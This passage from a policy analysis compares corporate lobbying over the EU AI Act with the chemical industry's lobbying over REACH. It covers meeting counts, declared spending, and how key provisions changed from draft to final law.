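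The total of 277 is a minimum, because in October 2023 most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings, and the search would have missed meetings about AI listed under vague titles. Leaving some lobbyists unidentified can only have lowered the industry share, since some of them may have worked for companies. The effect of the other omissions on that share is less clear. The MEPs who had to publish were those in charge of laws, whom companies had most reason to visit, so the share for all MEPs may have been lower than 67 per cent.

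Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of these, civil society had twelve, and academics or research institutes had one. Google alone had ten, two fewer than all civil society organisations together. Industry's share was 86.6 per cent, which the group has quoted as 86 per cent, for instance in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023).

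Three months later, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported a lower figure, writing that 78 per cent of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. A press release from the same campaign misstated the 78 per cent as the share of senior officials who had met industry. Neither text includes the number of meetings or a method.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the figures cover different periods. An article in Social Europe introduced the earlier percentages with the words "so far this year", and the count of 97 meetings dates from before the end of the trilogues. By March 2024 the group could have counted the whole of 2023. However, the mix of meetings would have had to change sharply late in the year. If the original 97 meetings stood, the share would fall to 78 per cent after eleven more meetings, none of them with industry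 (84 of 108), or after thirty more, half of them with industry (99 of 127). The researchers may instead have changed their categories. "Corporate interests" may be narrower than "industry and trade associations", and moving eight of the 84 meetings out of the industry column gives 76 of 97, also 78 per cent, without any new meetings. It is impossible to choose between these explanations without the later counts. It is safest to treat 84 of 97 as a part-year count with a known method and 78 per cent as the group's later figure for the full year.

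All these counts cover only the EU institutions. They leave out national ministers, with whom Mistral and Aleph Alpha had some of their most important meetings.

### What the two industries spend

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the digital industry's declared lobbying budgets three times, starting with *The Lobby Network* (2021). The number of organisations behind each total comes from Social Europe's *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* for the first, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) for the second, and TechCentral.ie (2025) for the third. The averages in the last column are each total divided by its number of organisations.

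| Study | Organisations | Declared annual spending | Average per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 | €97 million | €158,000 |
| 2023 | 651 | €113 million | €174,000 |
| 2025 | 733 | €151 million | €206,000 |

Spending rose by more than half in four years, before adjusting for inflation. Part of the increase came from new registrants, as the number of organisations grew by a fifth, but the average budget also rose by 30 per cent. The 2023 study used the lower end of each spending band, except in the lowest band, where it used the midpoint. In *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, Stieffatre (2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the recent arrivals in Brussels that contributed to the increase.

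Most of the recent growth in the tech industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels came from outside the ten largest spenders, which include Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the trade association DigitalEurope. According to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, these ten declared €49 million in 2025, up from €40 million two years before. That €9 million was part of a €38 million increase across the industry, and the top ten's share of the total fell slightly, from 35 to 32 per cent. The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* also reports that the industry had 890 lobbyists in 2025, up from 699.

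The 2026 figure for the technology industry, €73 million, covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare €1 million or more, because LobbyControl's table for that year leaves out smaller spenders. It therefore does not show that spending halved. On the same basis, chemical and agricultural companies and their associations declared €46.5 million, about two-thirds of the technology total. Declared spending by the technology industry has grown by 58 per cent since 2020. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) reports a similar rise, 61 per cent, for chemicals and agri-food. Cefic, the chemical industry's association, declares €12.29 million, more than any other organisation on the register. Meta, the biggest-spending company, declares just over €10 million. Cefic's whole budget is €47.3 million, so by its own account much of its work is not lobbying.

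Which industry leads in lobbying depends on how one groups the companies. In May 2023 Agence Europe's *Chemicals, Corporate Europe Observatory denounces lobbying of chemical industry* reported Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that the seven main chemical lobbies outstripped Big Tech. Four months later the same group said that the technology sector led when it compared that sector's ten largest spenders with the ten largest in the car industry and in finance. Social Europe's *Big toxics and their lobby firepower* reported that the seven chemical lobbies had held 249 meetings with the top level of the Commission since December 2014 and had 495 passes to Parliament.

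### Recent meetings

The large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Together that is about three every working day, which agrees with the average in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). AI was the subject they raised most often. Comparing the 146 with the 97 meetings of 2023 doesn't show that lobbying on AI has intensified, because the 2023 count covers every organisation's meetings on one subject, while the 2025 count covers a few companies' meetings on all subjects.

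Chemical companies were lobbying the same Commission over a revision of REACH, which it had promised in 2020. Corporate Europe Observatory went through the minutes of meetings that the Commission's president, a vice-president and the commissioners for the environment and for deregulation held in 2025. Food Packaging Forum's *Analysis shows ongoing lobbying efforts from chemicals industry against REACH revision* (2026) reports 93 meetings with industry and 14 with NGOs in its summary, but 19 with NGOs in the body of the article. Industry's share is 87 per cent if the summary is right and 83 per cent if the body is. The 87 per cent is almost the same as the AI count for 2023, but this is partly chance, because the chemicals count covered a handful of offices and included only industry and NGOs.

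The REACH count is more informative than the AI one because researchers could see from the minutes what companies had asked for. In five of the 93 meetings, the company appeared to want a more ambitious revision. On the five most disputed issues, industry opposed four changes, including a duty to register safety data on polymers, and supported the fifth, an extra analysis before the authorities regulate a substance. Counting all 93 meetings as pressure in one direction would miss these differences. No one has sorted the 84 AI meetings of 2023 by what companies asked for, and Google and Microsoft wanted different things that autumn.

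### One set of meetings, three industry shares

Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because each study chooses its own categories and denominator. The Commission's meetings between December 2024 and early April 2025 show how much this matters. Trindade Pereira (2025), in *Who has the Commission had meetings with*, gives nearly 37 per cent to companies, almost 30 per cent to trade and business associations and 16 per cent to NGOs. The remaining 17 per cent or so went to everyone else, a group that on the register includes trade unions, universities and public authorities. In every 100 meetings, then:

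- companies alone had 37, an industry share of 37 per cent;
- companies and trade associations together had 67, a share of 67 per cent;
- if one drops the 17 meetings with everyone else and compares business only with NGOs, business had 67 out of 83, a share of 81 per cent.

Each line counts the same meetings differently. The REACH revision figures of 83 to 87 per cent use the third line's method, so they should be compared with the Commission's general figure of 81 per cent. By that measure, chemical companies had only a little more than business's usual share. The 2023 AI count consists almost entirely of meetings with business and civil society. Leaving out its single academic meeting gives business 84 of 96 meetings, or 87.5 per cent, also somewhat above the usual level. The comparison is rough because the general figure covers more officials and a later period.

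Comparing different periods can mislead in the same way. Since the rules changed in December 2024, figures for the Commission as a whole have included a thousand or so managers who had published nothing before, which would distort a comparison of NGOs' share of meetings under the first and second von der Leyen Commissions. The change does not explain the fall in NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' cabinets, because cabinets had to publish under both. That share fell from 22 per cent under the first Commission to 16 per cent under the second, according to a finding by the news service Table.Media that LobbyControl cites.

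By Kergueno's count for 2026, business makes up 47 per cent of registered organisations and NGOs 27 per cent, so NGOs get fewer meetings than their share of the register would suggest. Access is also very uneven within business. Five hundred organisations, about 3 per cent of those on the register, had 47 per cent of all Commission meetings.

### Why access figures cannot show influence

Industry clearly had most of the contact on AI in 2023. Companies would lose their majority of Commission meetings only if Corporate Europe Observatory had miscoded at least 36 of the 84 it counted as industry meetings. The published records don't show why companies had so many more, because they list meetings that took place but not requests that officials refused. If companies asked for seven times as many meetings as civil society groups, an official who accepted every request would produce a seven-to-one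 ratio. If both sides asked equally often, the same ratio would mean that officials were choosing companies, which would be much worse.

Companies also lobby hardest when a law threatens them, so a high number of meetings is ambiguous. MEPs held 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, their busiest month, just as the co-rapporteurs proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament dropped that proposal and in June adopted a separate set of duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory counts this as a success for the lobbying, but compared with no duties at all it was a defeat. The number of meetings is equally consistent with both readings. Spending is ambiguous too, because a company may raise its budget when it is losing. Kergueno, whose organisation campaigns for balanced access, concedes in his 2025 analysis that "access does not equal legislative impact".

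Lobbying registers and meeting records omit some of the most important contact. While preparing the Digital Omnibus, the Commission held five workshops that it called "reality checks". LobbyControl counts 138 attendees, including 114 companies and nine civil society organisations. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft revision of its consultation rules does not require participants in such workshops to register or the Commission to publish who attended. If lobbying moves from meetings to workshops, the published number of meetings could fall while companies' access grows.

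The same study examines Omnibus I, a law that cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers for abuses. Kergueno and colleagues compared key legislators' meetings with the positions of the companies they had met, and found that large corporations and companies with links to the United States were over-represented. This comparison is better evidence than a count of meetings because it can show whether the companies that got meetings wanted what the law later contained. It cannot show what the legislators would have done without the meetings. The Commission had already pledged to reduce the reporting burden on companies, and officials who intend to cut rules have their own reasons to invite the firms that want them cut.

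## How the REACH text changed between 2001 and 2006

Successive drafts of a law show what legislators took out or put back, which records of meetings cannot. REACH has five public versions: the Commission's White Paper (a policy paper) of February 2001, its draft of May 2003, its formal proposal of October 2003, the first positions of Parliament and Council in late 2005, and the law of December 2006. Industry won most of its concessions in 2003 and in autumn 2005, and in 2006 environmental groups and their allies won back some of what they had lost. Four provisions changed most across these versions.

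| Provision | Draft of May 2003 | Final law | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics | Covered | Exempt from registration | September 2003 |
| Substances made in 1 to 10 tonnes a year | Registration with a safety report | Registration with less test data and no safety report | September 2003 and autumn 2005 |
| Test data on a substance that several companies make | No single joint registration | One registration per substance, with protection for business secrets | Council, 2005 |
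| Replacement of the most hazardous substances | No general duty | A replacement plan where a suitable alternative exists, and stricter rules for persistent substances | Late 2006 |

### The White Paper of 2001

REACH began with governments that wanted stricter rules. *Taking Advantage of Institutional Possibilities and Network Opportunities* (Broman 2008), which draws on interviews with negotiators, attributes the paper that environment ministers discussed at Chester in 1998 to Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. Germany and the United Kingdom later worked to soften the law. Swedes also held several important posts: Margot Wallström was environment commissioner, Eva Hellsten ran the Commission's chemicals unit, and Inger Schörling, a Green, wrote Parliament's report on the White Paper. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the German chemical industry portrayed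 REACH as the idea of a country with no large chemical production to lose. According to Broman, though, chemicals were Sweden's third-largest industrial sector.

The White Paper was already a compromise between two Commission departments (Hey, Jacob and Volkery, 2006, *Better regulation by new governance hybrids*). The enterprise department wanted less testing of new substances, and it wanted regulators to consider people's actual exposure to a substance as well as its hazardous properties. The environment department wanted companies to register the old substances under the "no data, no market" rule. Each got what it most wanted. In return, the environment department agreed early on to give up a duty to replace very hazardous substances.

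Corporate Europe Observatory instead describes the White Paper as a plan to make companies replace such substances wherever a safer alternative was viable. The reactions of 2001 fit Hey and colleagues' version better. In June the environment ministers asked for stronger wording on replacement than the White Paper contained. In November Parliament voted 242 to 169 to ask for wider controls on hazardous substances, with the main centre-right group against. So the first weakening came from bargaining inside the Commission, and for a while both lawmaking bodies wanted more than the Commission had offered.

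Cefic had lobbied hard against Parliament's report, and Germany's chemical association bought newspaper advertisements urging members to reject it. Cefic still presented itself as a partner, though, and promoted a voluntary programme to publish data on 1,000 high-volume chemicals. Its approach changed in June 2002, when Eggert Voscherau of the German company BASF became its president. He said the plans would "de-industrialise Europe". In summer 2003 BASF's Jürgen Strube became president of UNICE, the European employers' confederation, which also represented the many manufacturers that use chemicals without making them. BASF people now led both organisations. Industry backed its warnings with forecasts of heavy job losses, the best known from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. It also won over the chemical workers' union EMCEF.

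The Transatlantic Business Dialogue, a forum of large American and European companies, warned that REACH would require tests on 12 million animals. Corporate Europe Observatory says this figure "came out of the blue", but parts of the animal protection movement then turned against the law. Environmental organisations also raised concerns about animal testing, and Broman's interviewees said the issue divided the law's supporters just when they needed to answer the cost studies.

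### From the May 2003 draft to the October proposal

The draft that the Commission put online in May 2003 ran to some 1,200 pages. It covered polymers, required a safety report even for substances made in small amounts, and included a general duty of care for companies. The two departments disagreed even about how much room the response form should give people to raise other grievances. This delayed the form, according to IISD Reporting Services' monthly news digest, *Chemicals Management Media Reports* (2003).

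Hey and colleagues count 6,400 replies and say that most came from workers whom companies and trade unions had mobilised to complain about possible job losses. Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that industry sent half of them would be consistent with this only if it counted some of the workers as industry. Either way, the number of replies says more about who organised a campaign than about what the public thought. The Commission nonetheless made large changes afterwards:

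- It exempted polymers from registration.
- It dropped the safety report for substances made in quantities below 10 tonnes a year.
- It removed the general duty of care, and the precautionary principle (acting before the evidence of harm is complete) no longer guided the text.
- It relaxed the rules on chemicals contained in finished goods.
- It extended companies' right to keep information confidential.

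Companies could also get permission to use a substance of very high concern by showing "adequate control" of the risk, even where a safer alternative existed. The Commission's estimate of REACH's direct cost over eleven years fell from €12.6 billion to €2.3 billion.

Environmental groups called the October proposal a "mere shadow" of the earlier plans. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that only about 10 per cent of existing chemicals would now get a proper safety assessment. According to its own notes, around 10,000 substances were sold in quantities above 10 tonnes. That is a tenth of the 100,000 on the old official list but a third of the 30,000 that companies would have to register, and nobody knew how many of the rest were still on the market. The proposal did cut the number of proper assessments, but the 10 per cent figure exaggerates the cut.

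### The letter of 20 September 2003

Between the two versions, Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder wrote to Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, that the planned law would endanger the Lisbon strategy, the competitiveness plan that EU governments had agreed in 2000. They objected to a complicated and costly registration procedure and a lack of priorities, and warned of "unacceptable effects on the competitiveness of EU business". They reminded Prodi that governments had agreed to cut red tape, and said the Commission should assess how all its important projects would affect industry. They also asked it to work with the Council presidency and the Competitiveness Council. Other governments received copies, and Denmark's arrived by the end of the month, according to Folketinget, the Danish parliament.

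Hey and colleagues call the letter exceptional because it challenged the Commission's sole right to propose laws, and say it contributed strongly to the leaner October text. The dates suggest it had a smaller effect. The leaders signed it on a Saturday. On the Monday, most industry ministers followed Germany in asking the Commission to limit its proposals to what was strictly necessary, as Agence Europe's *Most industry ministers confirm hostility to draft legislation on chemical products* (2003) reported. By the Thursday, the press was already describing a revised draft without polymers and with lighter duties below 10 tonnes. Officials could hardly have rewritten a text of that length in five days, so they had probably decided on the largest cuts before the letter arrived. The three governments may have pressed for the same cuts in private over the summer, and the letter may have made it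 harder for Wallström to reverse them before the Commission adopted its proposal on 29 October.

In an earlier letter, sent in February 2003, Schröder, Chirac and Blair (2003) wrote to Costas Simitis, the Greek prime minister, ahead of that spring's summit. They did not mention chemicals, but they asked that the Competitiveness Council "be consulted effectively on all relevant projects" and wrote that European industry could not serve as "a laboratory for regulatory experiments". In July Voscherau said that industry must not be "a test laboratory for a bureaucratic regulatory experiment". The order of publication suggests that, if one side borrowed the phrase from the other, Cefic took it from the governments, although both may have taken it from an older source. The February letter also shows that the three leaders had adopted the competitiveness argument as general policy before the May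 draft appeared. This fits the view that governments were pursuing their own aims at least as well as it fits the view that industry had captured them.

### The American campaign

The US government lobbied against REACH throughout this period. The main source is *A Special Interest Case Study* (2004), often called the Waxman report after Henry Waxman, the congressman who commissioned it. Democratic minority staff on the House Committee on Government Reform wrote it in an election year, and it stresses that the chemical industry had given George W. Bush over $900,000. But its evidence consists of cables, emails and memos from four federal agencies, which a small environmental group, the Environmental Health Fund, had obtained through freedom of information requests and from anonymous sources.

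According to a Commerce Department paper, officials advised the industry to settle quickly on a position and strategy so it could help influence the EU's draft. On 21 March 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell cabled 36 embassies outside the EU, telling them to object to a "costly, burdensome, and complex" system. He said $8.8 billion of products were at risk. That figure came from a draft study by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's US trade association. The council had assumed that the EU might ban imports of goods such as computers. The staff found no sign that the government had checked the figure.

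In spring 2003 Catherine Novelli, an assistant US trade representative, "tasked" the chemical industry and the chip-maker Intel with writing themes for the government to use. They presented the themes on 3 April. An official listed eleven of them in an email the next day, and all eleven appeared in the cable that Powell sent to embassies in the EU on 29 April. The email also named Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland as countries to target, and listed which company or association would coordinate the work in most of them. The official wrote that someone had to "get to the Swedes and Finns" and neutralise their environmental arguments, and thought that only other ministers or heads of government could take on Wallström.

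Five months later three heads of government did so, and the House Committee on Government Reform minority staff present this as a sign that the campaign worked. The February letter weakens that inference because it shows that the three had already joined forces over competitiveness before the email was written. Another of the report's examples is weaker evidence. In March 2002 the US ambassador in Berlin noted with satisfaction that a joint paper by the German government, industry and unions echoed many American positions. But the paper was dated only three days after the visit by US officials that he was reporting on, so most of it had probably been written before they arrived.

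The October proposal matches the American requests more closely. In his April cable, Powell asked the Commission to exclude certain polymers and most of the chemicals in finished goods, and to carry out a full impact assessment. The May draft still included polymers, but by late September the Commission had dropped them, relaxed the rules on finished goods and promised a new assessment. European companies were also pressing for a lighter law, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the Americans.

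The trade association had no such doubts, and its annual report for 2003 credited its efforts, including "a major intervention by the U.S. government", with "significant concessions". Its president, Greg Lebedev, told colleagues in the industry in May 2004 that the work had succeeded, but he had reason to exaggerate because they had paid for the lobbying. Stefan Scheuer of the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of green groups, said the Americans had got 90 per cent of what they wanted, and he too had reason to exaggerate. Neither account fits well with the October proposal, which kept compulsory registration for some 30,000 substances, although American industry had wanted voluntary measures instead.

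Pasquier (2022), in *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance*, argues that EU leaders pushed back against an American-led attempt to stop the law, then used a World Trade Organization committee to win over trading partners. REACH later became a model for chemical laws elsewhere, and the US Congress reformed its own chemicals law in 2016. This is compatible with the Waxman report, since the Americans may have helped to soften REACH even though they failed to stop it.

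### Industry ministers take over the file

Italy held the Council presidency in the second half of 2003 and assigned REACH to the Competitiveness Council. Hey and colleagues attribute the move to the three leaders' intervention, but the EU's heads of government had already asked that Council in March to get involved in the law. No government formally opposed the change, according to Broman. Denmark signalled its disagreement by sending its environment minister to the meetings.

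Industry had expected a friendlier forum than it got. Officials from both economic and environment ministries sat in the working group that reviewed the text, and in Germany the environment ministry continued to coordinate the national position. The group looked mainly for ways to get the same protection for less money. Britain and Hungary proposed "one substance, one registration", which would require all the companies that make a substance to cooperate on a single set of data about its properties. By one estimate this would cut registration costs by up to 30 per cent, and it would also avoid duplicate animal tests. Several delegations wanted companies to register the most persistent substances early, which would have made the proposal stricter. Hey and colleagues conclude that sharing responsibility with economic ministries weakened several provisions but also protected the law from outright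 rejection.

Joint registration is the change to REACH that best fits the industry's description of lobbying as correction, because it removed a cost without removing a safeguard. But two governments proposed it, one of them led by a signatory of the September letter, and a survey of participants later found that people who favoured strict rules tended to support it.

### The cuts of autumn 2005

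Parliament could have voted on the proposal before the June 2004 elections, while a majority still favoured an ambitious law, but its committees argued for months over which of them should handle it. Members of the more industry-friendly committees hoped the elections would help them. In the new Parliament, the environment committee's rapporteur, the Italian Socialist Guido Sacconi, broadly defended the Commission's proposal. Hartmut Nassauer, a German Christian Democrat who wrote the internal market committee's report, sided with the industry federations. After a study that industry had commissioned from the consultancy KPMG found only moderate costs, companies put less effort into impact assessments and more into lobbying Parliament.

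The dispute was about substances made in amounts of 1 to 10 tonnes a year. In summer 2005 two of the new member states proposed cutting the compulsory tests for them. Some Christian Democrat and Social Democrat members informally supported the idea, as did officials in the enterprise department, which had defended the joint proposal, at least officially, since 2001. Günter Verheugen, the commissioner for industry, circulated an unofficial text along similar lines. In October Wallström, who by then had a different portfolio, complained to the Commission's president that the text reflected industry's interests and had bypassed the other commissioners.

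Germany was changing government at the same time. Members of Parliament who wanted a lighter law had delayed the vote, hoping that the September election would help them in the Council. Britain, which held the presidency, feared that a new German government would reopen everything, and gave up much of the data required on low-volume chemicals to get an agreement first. Sacconi saw support for the original text collapsing in his own group and in the Council, and in November he and Nassauer agreed on a compromise. Parliament adopted it by 398 votes to 148. On 13 December the ministers unanimously reached a similar agreement.

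The effect was large, because most substances REACH covers are in this band. Chris Davies, the Liberals' negotiator, later said more than 17,000 chemicals would escape rigorous examination. Industry had argued that testing costs would drive small producers and low-volume products out of the market. But the negotiators settled when they did because of an election and a shift inside the Commission, so the vote is not evidence that this argument convinced them.

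### Where the lines of conflict ran

Between December 2005 and June 2006, the Swedish political scientists Lindgren and Persson surveyed officials, members of Parliament, companies, unions and campaigners who had worked on the law. Their paper, *The Structure of Conflict over EU Chemicals Policy* (2008), reports 651 answers, a response rate of 37 per cent. They asked how far each person agreed with seven contested points, including the sharing of test data and the replacement of hazardous substances. They used the answers to build a scale from 0 (least in favour of EU regulation) to 1 (most in favour), then tested whether a person's position depended more on their country or on the interest they said they represented.

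The type of interest people represented accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in how favourable they were, while the size of the national chemical industry and national income together accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Representatives of environmental interests averaged 0.82 and those of industry 0.57. Health representatives were close to the environmentalists. Workers' representatives averaged 0.70, about halfway between environmentalists and industry, which helps to explain why Cefic could win over a union. Consumer representatives averaged 0.64, which was not statistically different from industry. Animal welfare representatives were the least favourable, but there were only six of them.

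The survey seems to contradict the history of the negotiations, in which governments with large chemical industries asked for exemptions. Broman places Britain, Germany, France, Ireland, Malta and Poland on that side, against Sweden and Denmark, and her interviewees described German members of Parliament as united across party lines. Both findings can be true if the governments were divided internally. The British and German governments had environment ministries that wanted the law to work, and a national position depended on which ministry or leader prevailed. Sweden's enterprise ministry had doubts, while large companies such as IKEA, H&M and Electrolux supported the country's strict approach. On this reading, the three heads of government who backed the September letter were taking one side of an argument that was also going on inside their own governments.

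The survey has limits as evidence about the text. Respondents who said they represented industry had already revealed a good deal about their opinions, so some link between affiliation and opinion was bound to appear. The scale also depends mostly on two questions, about precaution and replacement, and hardly at all on the question about low-volume substances, perhaps because that question was ambiguously worded. The scale therefore measures the conflict over hazardous substances, which was still open in 2006, much better than the conflict over test data, which politicians had just settled. Only 16 per cent of the people approached in Parliament replied.

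### The ground won back in 2006

In November 2005, however, a narrow majority in Parliament made the rules on authorisation, the permission companies need to use the most dangerous substances, stricter than the Commission had proposed. The Council's text, which became its formal position in June 2006, had weaker rules on replacing these substances, and the second reading was largely a fight over this difference. Cefic urged MEPs to support the Council's position, with no compulsory replacement and time limits on permits set only case by case. That June the United States, Brazil, India and several other countries issued a statement against compulsory replacement.

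As part of environmental groups' campaign, WWF tested the blood of 39 members of Parliament and 14 ministers for industrial chemicals and found 43 in the Spanish environment minister. Nobody has shown that this changed a vote. Sweden's chemicals agency influenced the text more directly by supplying wording, as companies did. Its experts wrote passages on replacing hazardous chemicals for the Council's working groups, and the Finnish presidency, which had also made replacement a priority, later proposed some of them.

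In October Parliament's environment committee voted almost unanimously for stricter rules. Six trilogues followed. Sacconi walked out of the last one, and the next day the Finns sent the other governments a new text of about 100 pages that included replacement. Some of Broman's interviewees suspected that Sacconi had known about it in advance. The negotiators reached a deal on 30 November, and Parliament approved it by 529 votes to 98. The Environment Council, not the Competitiveness Council, adopted the law on 18 December.

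The deal tightened authorisation in two ways. It closed the "adequate control" route for substances that persist and build up in living things, so companies could use them only where no suitable alternative existed. For these substances, the rule comes close to the compulsory replacement campaigners had wanted. For other substances of very high concern, an applicant had to submit a replacement plan if its own analysis found a suitable alternative. The Commission also had to review after six years whether to extend the stricter rule to chemicals that disrupt hormones.

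Industry kept its main gains on registration, and Sacconi gave up a general five-year limit on permits. Many substances that cause cancer could still get permits if their risks were adequately controlled. Carl Schlyter, a Swedish Green, called the result a "rotten apple". Lena Ek, a Swedish Liberal who had written the industry committee's report, would have preferred stricter rules on carcinogens and a duty of care, which the Commission had removed in 2003. Åsa Westlund, a Swedish Social Democrat, defended the compromise. If the talks had failed, the law would have gone to conciliation under the next Council presidency, Germany's, and she expected the chemical industry to put great pressure on the German government.

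## How the general-purpose AI rules changed between 2021 and 2024

REACH started as a strict draft that the Commission and governments then cut back, whereas the Commission's April 2021 proposal on AI placed no duties on developers of GPAI models. Over the next 32 months, legislators added some duties, postponed them, expanded them and finally narrowed them for all but the largest models. The table follows six provisions through the texts that dealt with such models. The negotiators did not publish their October 2023 draft, so its column relies on Corporate Europe Observatory's account, and a dash means that the group gives no detail.

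| Provision | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Draft tiers, October 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Commission to adapt the high-risk rules later | All foundation models | Risk-mitigation strategy for the most capable models | None, but model cards report tests for bias and security | Systemic-risk models only |
| Independent evaluation | Providers assess themselves | Independent experts take part | Outside vetting and audits for the most capable models | A governance body could check model cards | Systemic-risk models need evaluation, which providers may do themselves |
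| Copyright disclosure | None | Summary of copyrighted training data, for generative models | Measures to respect copyright and opt-outs | None | Copyright policy and summary of all training content, for every model |
| Energy reporting | None | Reduce energy use, measure and log it | – | None | Known or estimated use, in the technical documentation |
| Open-source exemption | No | No | – | No | Yes, from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
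| Maximum fine (the higher figure applies) | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €10 million or 2% | – | None at first | €15 million or 3% |

### The Council puts the question off

Commission officials at first saw no need to mention general-purpose AI models. They considered a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). Slovenia, which chaired the Council's talks in the second half of 2021, added the term to a draft that November, mainly to exclude such systems from the law. Under that draft, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring a company under the law, and whoever adapted the system to a high-risk use would be responsible for complying.

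France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. National officials discussed its draft on 17 May. The draft covered systems that perform general tasks such as image and speech recognition, including open-source ones, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Providers would have had to check their own systems against a lighter version of the high-risk rules. Some governments welcomed the idea, while others wanted general-purpose systems left out. Cédric O, later Mistral's lobbyist, was France's digital minister until that month. The presidency is supposed to broker agreement, so the draft does not prove that Paris wanted these rules. Still, French officials had put duties on developers into the Council's text eighteen months before their government led the opposition to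 such duties.

The companies objected quickly. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers", and wrote in July 2022 that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". In September, OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system by itself. *Time* magazine published the paper the following year. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which had taken over the chair from France, that the law needed no section on general-purpose AI. It argued that nobody could comply with the high-risk rules without knowing what a tool was for.

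BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft helped to create, organised a joint letter that September asking the EU to reject the proposals. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who runs the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of his network's small firms to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because exempting the original developers would leave the duties with small companies that build on their models. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter. It replied that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the rules would also cover many European start-ups.

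The US government sent the Czechs a non-paper in the same month, arguing that imposing the Act's risk-management duties on all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". Google had written something similar two months earlier. In the REACH fight, emails showed American officials collecting their arguments from companies. No one has published similar evidence for the 2022 non-paper, and officials in Washington may simply have agreed with the companies.

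Microsoft's point about unknown purposes was reasonable. The high-risk rules required a provider to manage the risks of a product's intended use, and the developer of a language model could not list the model's uses. The Czech presidency responded in September by tailoring the draft's requirements to such systems, as the Council of the EU (2022) explained to delegations. A later Council draft added a reference to Article 69, on voluntary codes of conduct, which France, Germany and Italy invoked a year later.

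The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the version that went to ministers, gave the Commission up to 18 months after the law entered into force to decide how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems. The Commission would do this by implementing act, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Providers could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, if they did so in good faith. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. Ministers agreed to this text in December 2022, four months before Mistral was founded, so governments had decided to exempt small developers without any lobbying from Mistral.

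Schyns calls the postponement a victory for the large technology companies, but some in industry disliked it. Bitkom (2022), Germany's digital industry association, objected to leaving such a central question to the Commission, then proposed line-by-line edits to the Council's text in case it survived. BusinessEurope, the employers' confederation formerly called UNICE, complained that broad rules for general-purpose AI were inconsistent with a risk-based law. The delay suited companies that hoped the duties would never come, but left others waiting to learn what they would have to do.

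### Parliament's Article 28b

The political groups in Parliament had taken sides before ChatGPT appeared. In 2022 the Greens and the Left proposed that any AI system with undetermined uses should count as high-risk. The conservative ECR group proposed almost the opposite, in wording close to Slovenia's draft. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developers to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the centre-right EPP wanted to add risk management, data governance and transparency. Companies were making similar arguments about who should bear the duties, but the centre-right and liberal members could also have borrowed from a Council draft.

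ChatGPT made the question of how to regulate general-purpose AI urgent. Axel Voss of the EPP objected that the co-rapporteurs' plan to class systems like it as high-risk would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". Parliament's political groups settled on a separate article for foundation models, and the full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

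Article 28b, which the European Parliament published as amendment 399, applied to every foundation model before release, including open-source models and models inside other products. It set seven duties for all of these models and three more for generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video. Under the most demanding duties, a provider had to show that it had found and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to reach appropriate levels of interpretability (how far people can understand why a model produces an output) and corrigibility (how far they can correct it), and involve independent experts in the evaluation.

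Parliament largely took this text's definition of a foundation model from a Stanford University paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A later Stanford study of leading models found that most providers fell well short of the draft duties, especially those on copyrighted data and energy. Campaigners used this as evidence that the companies needed regulating, while companies could say that nobody was able to comply. Rights groups were dissatisfied with the text. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said that Parliament covered such models "to a limited extent" and had retreated from its earlier, broader work on general-purpose AI.

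### What companies and Washington asked for in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said during a European tour that the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, and later withdrew the threat. Google's Sundar Pichai agreed with Commissioner Thierry Breton on a voluntary "AI Pact" to cover the period before the law applied. The companies' written papers, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government, were more specific. Comparing them with the final Act shows that the companies clearly succeeded on some points and clearly failed on others.

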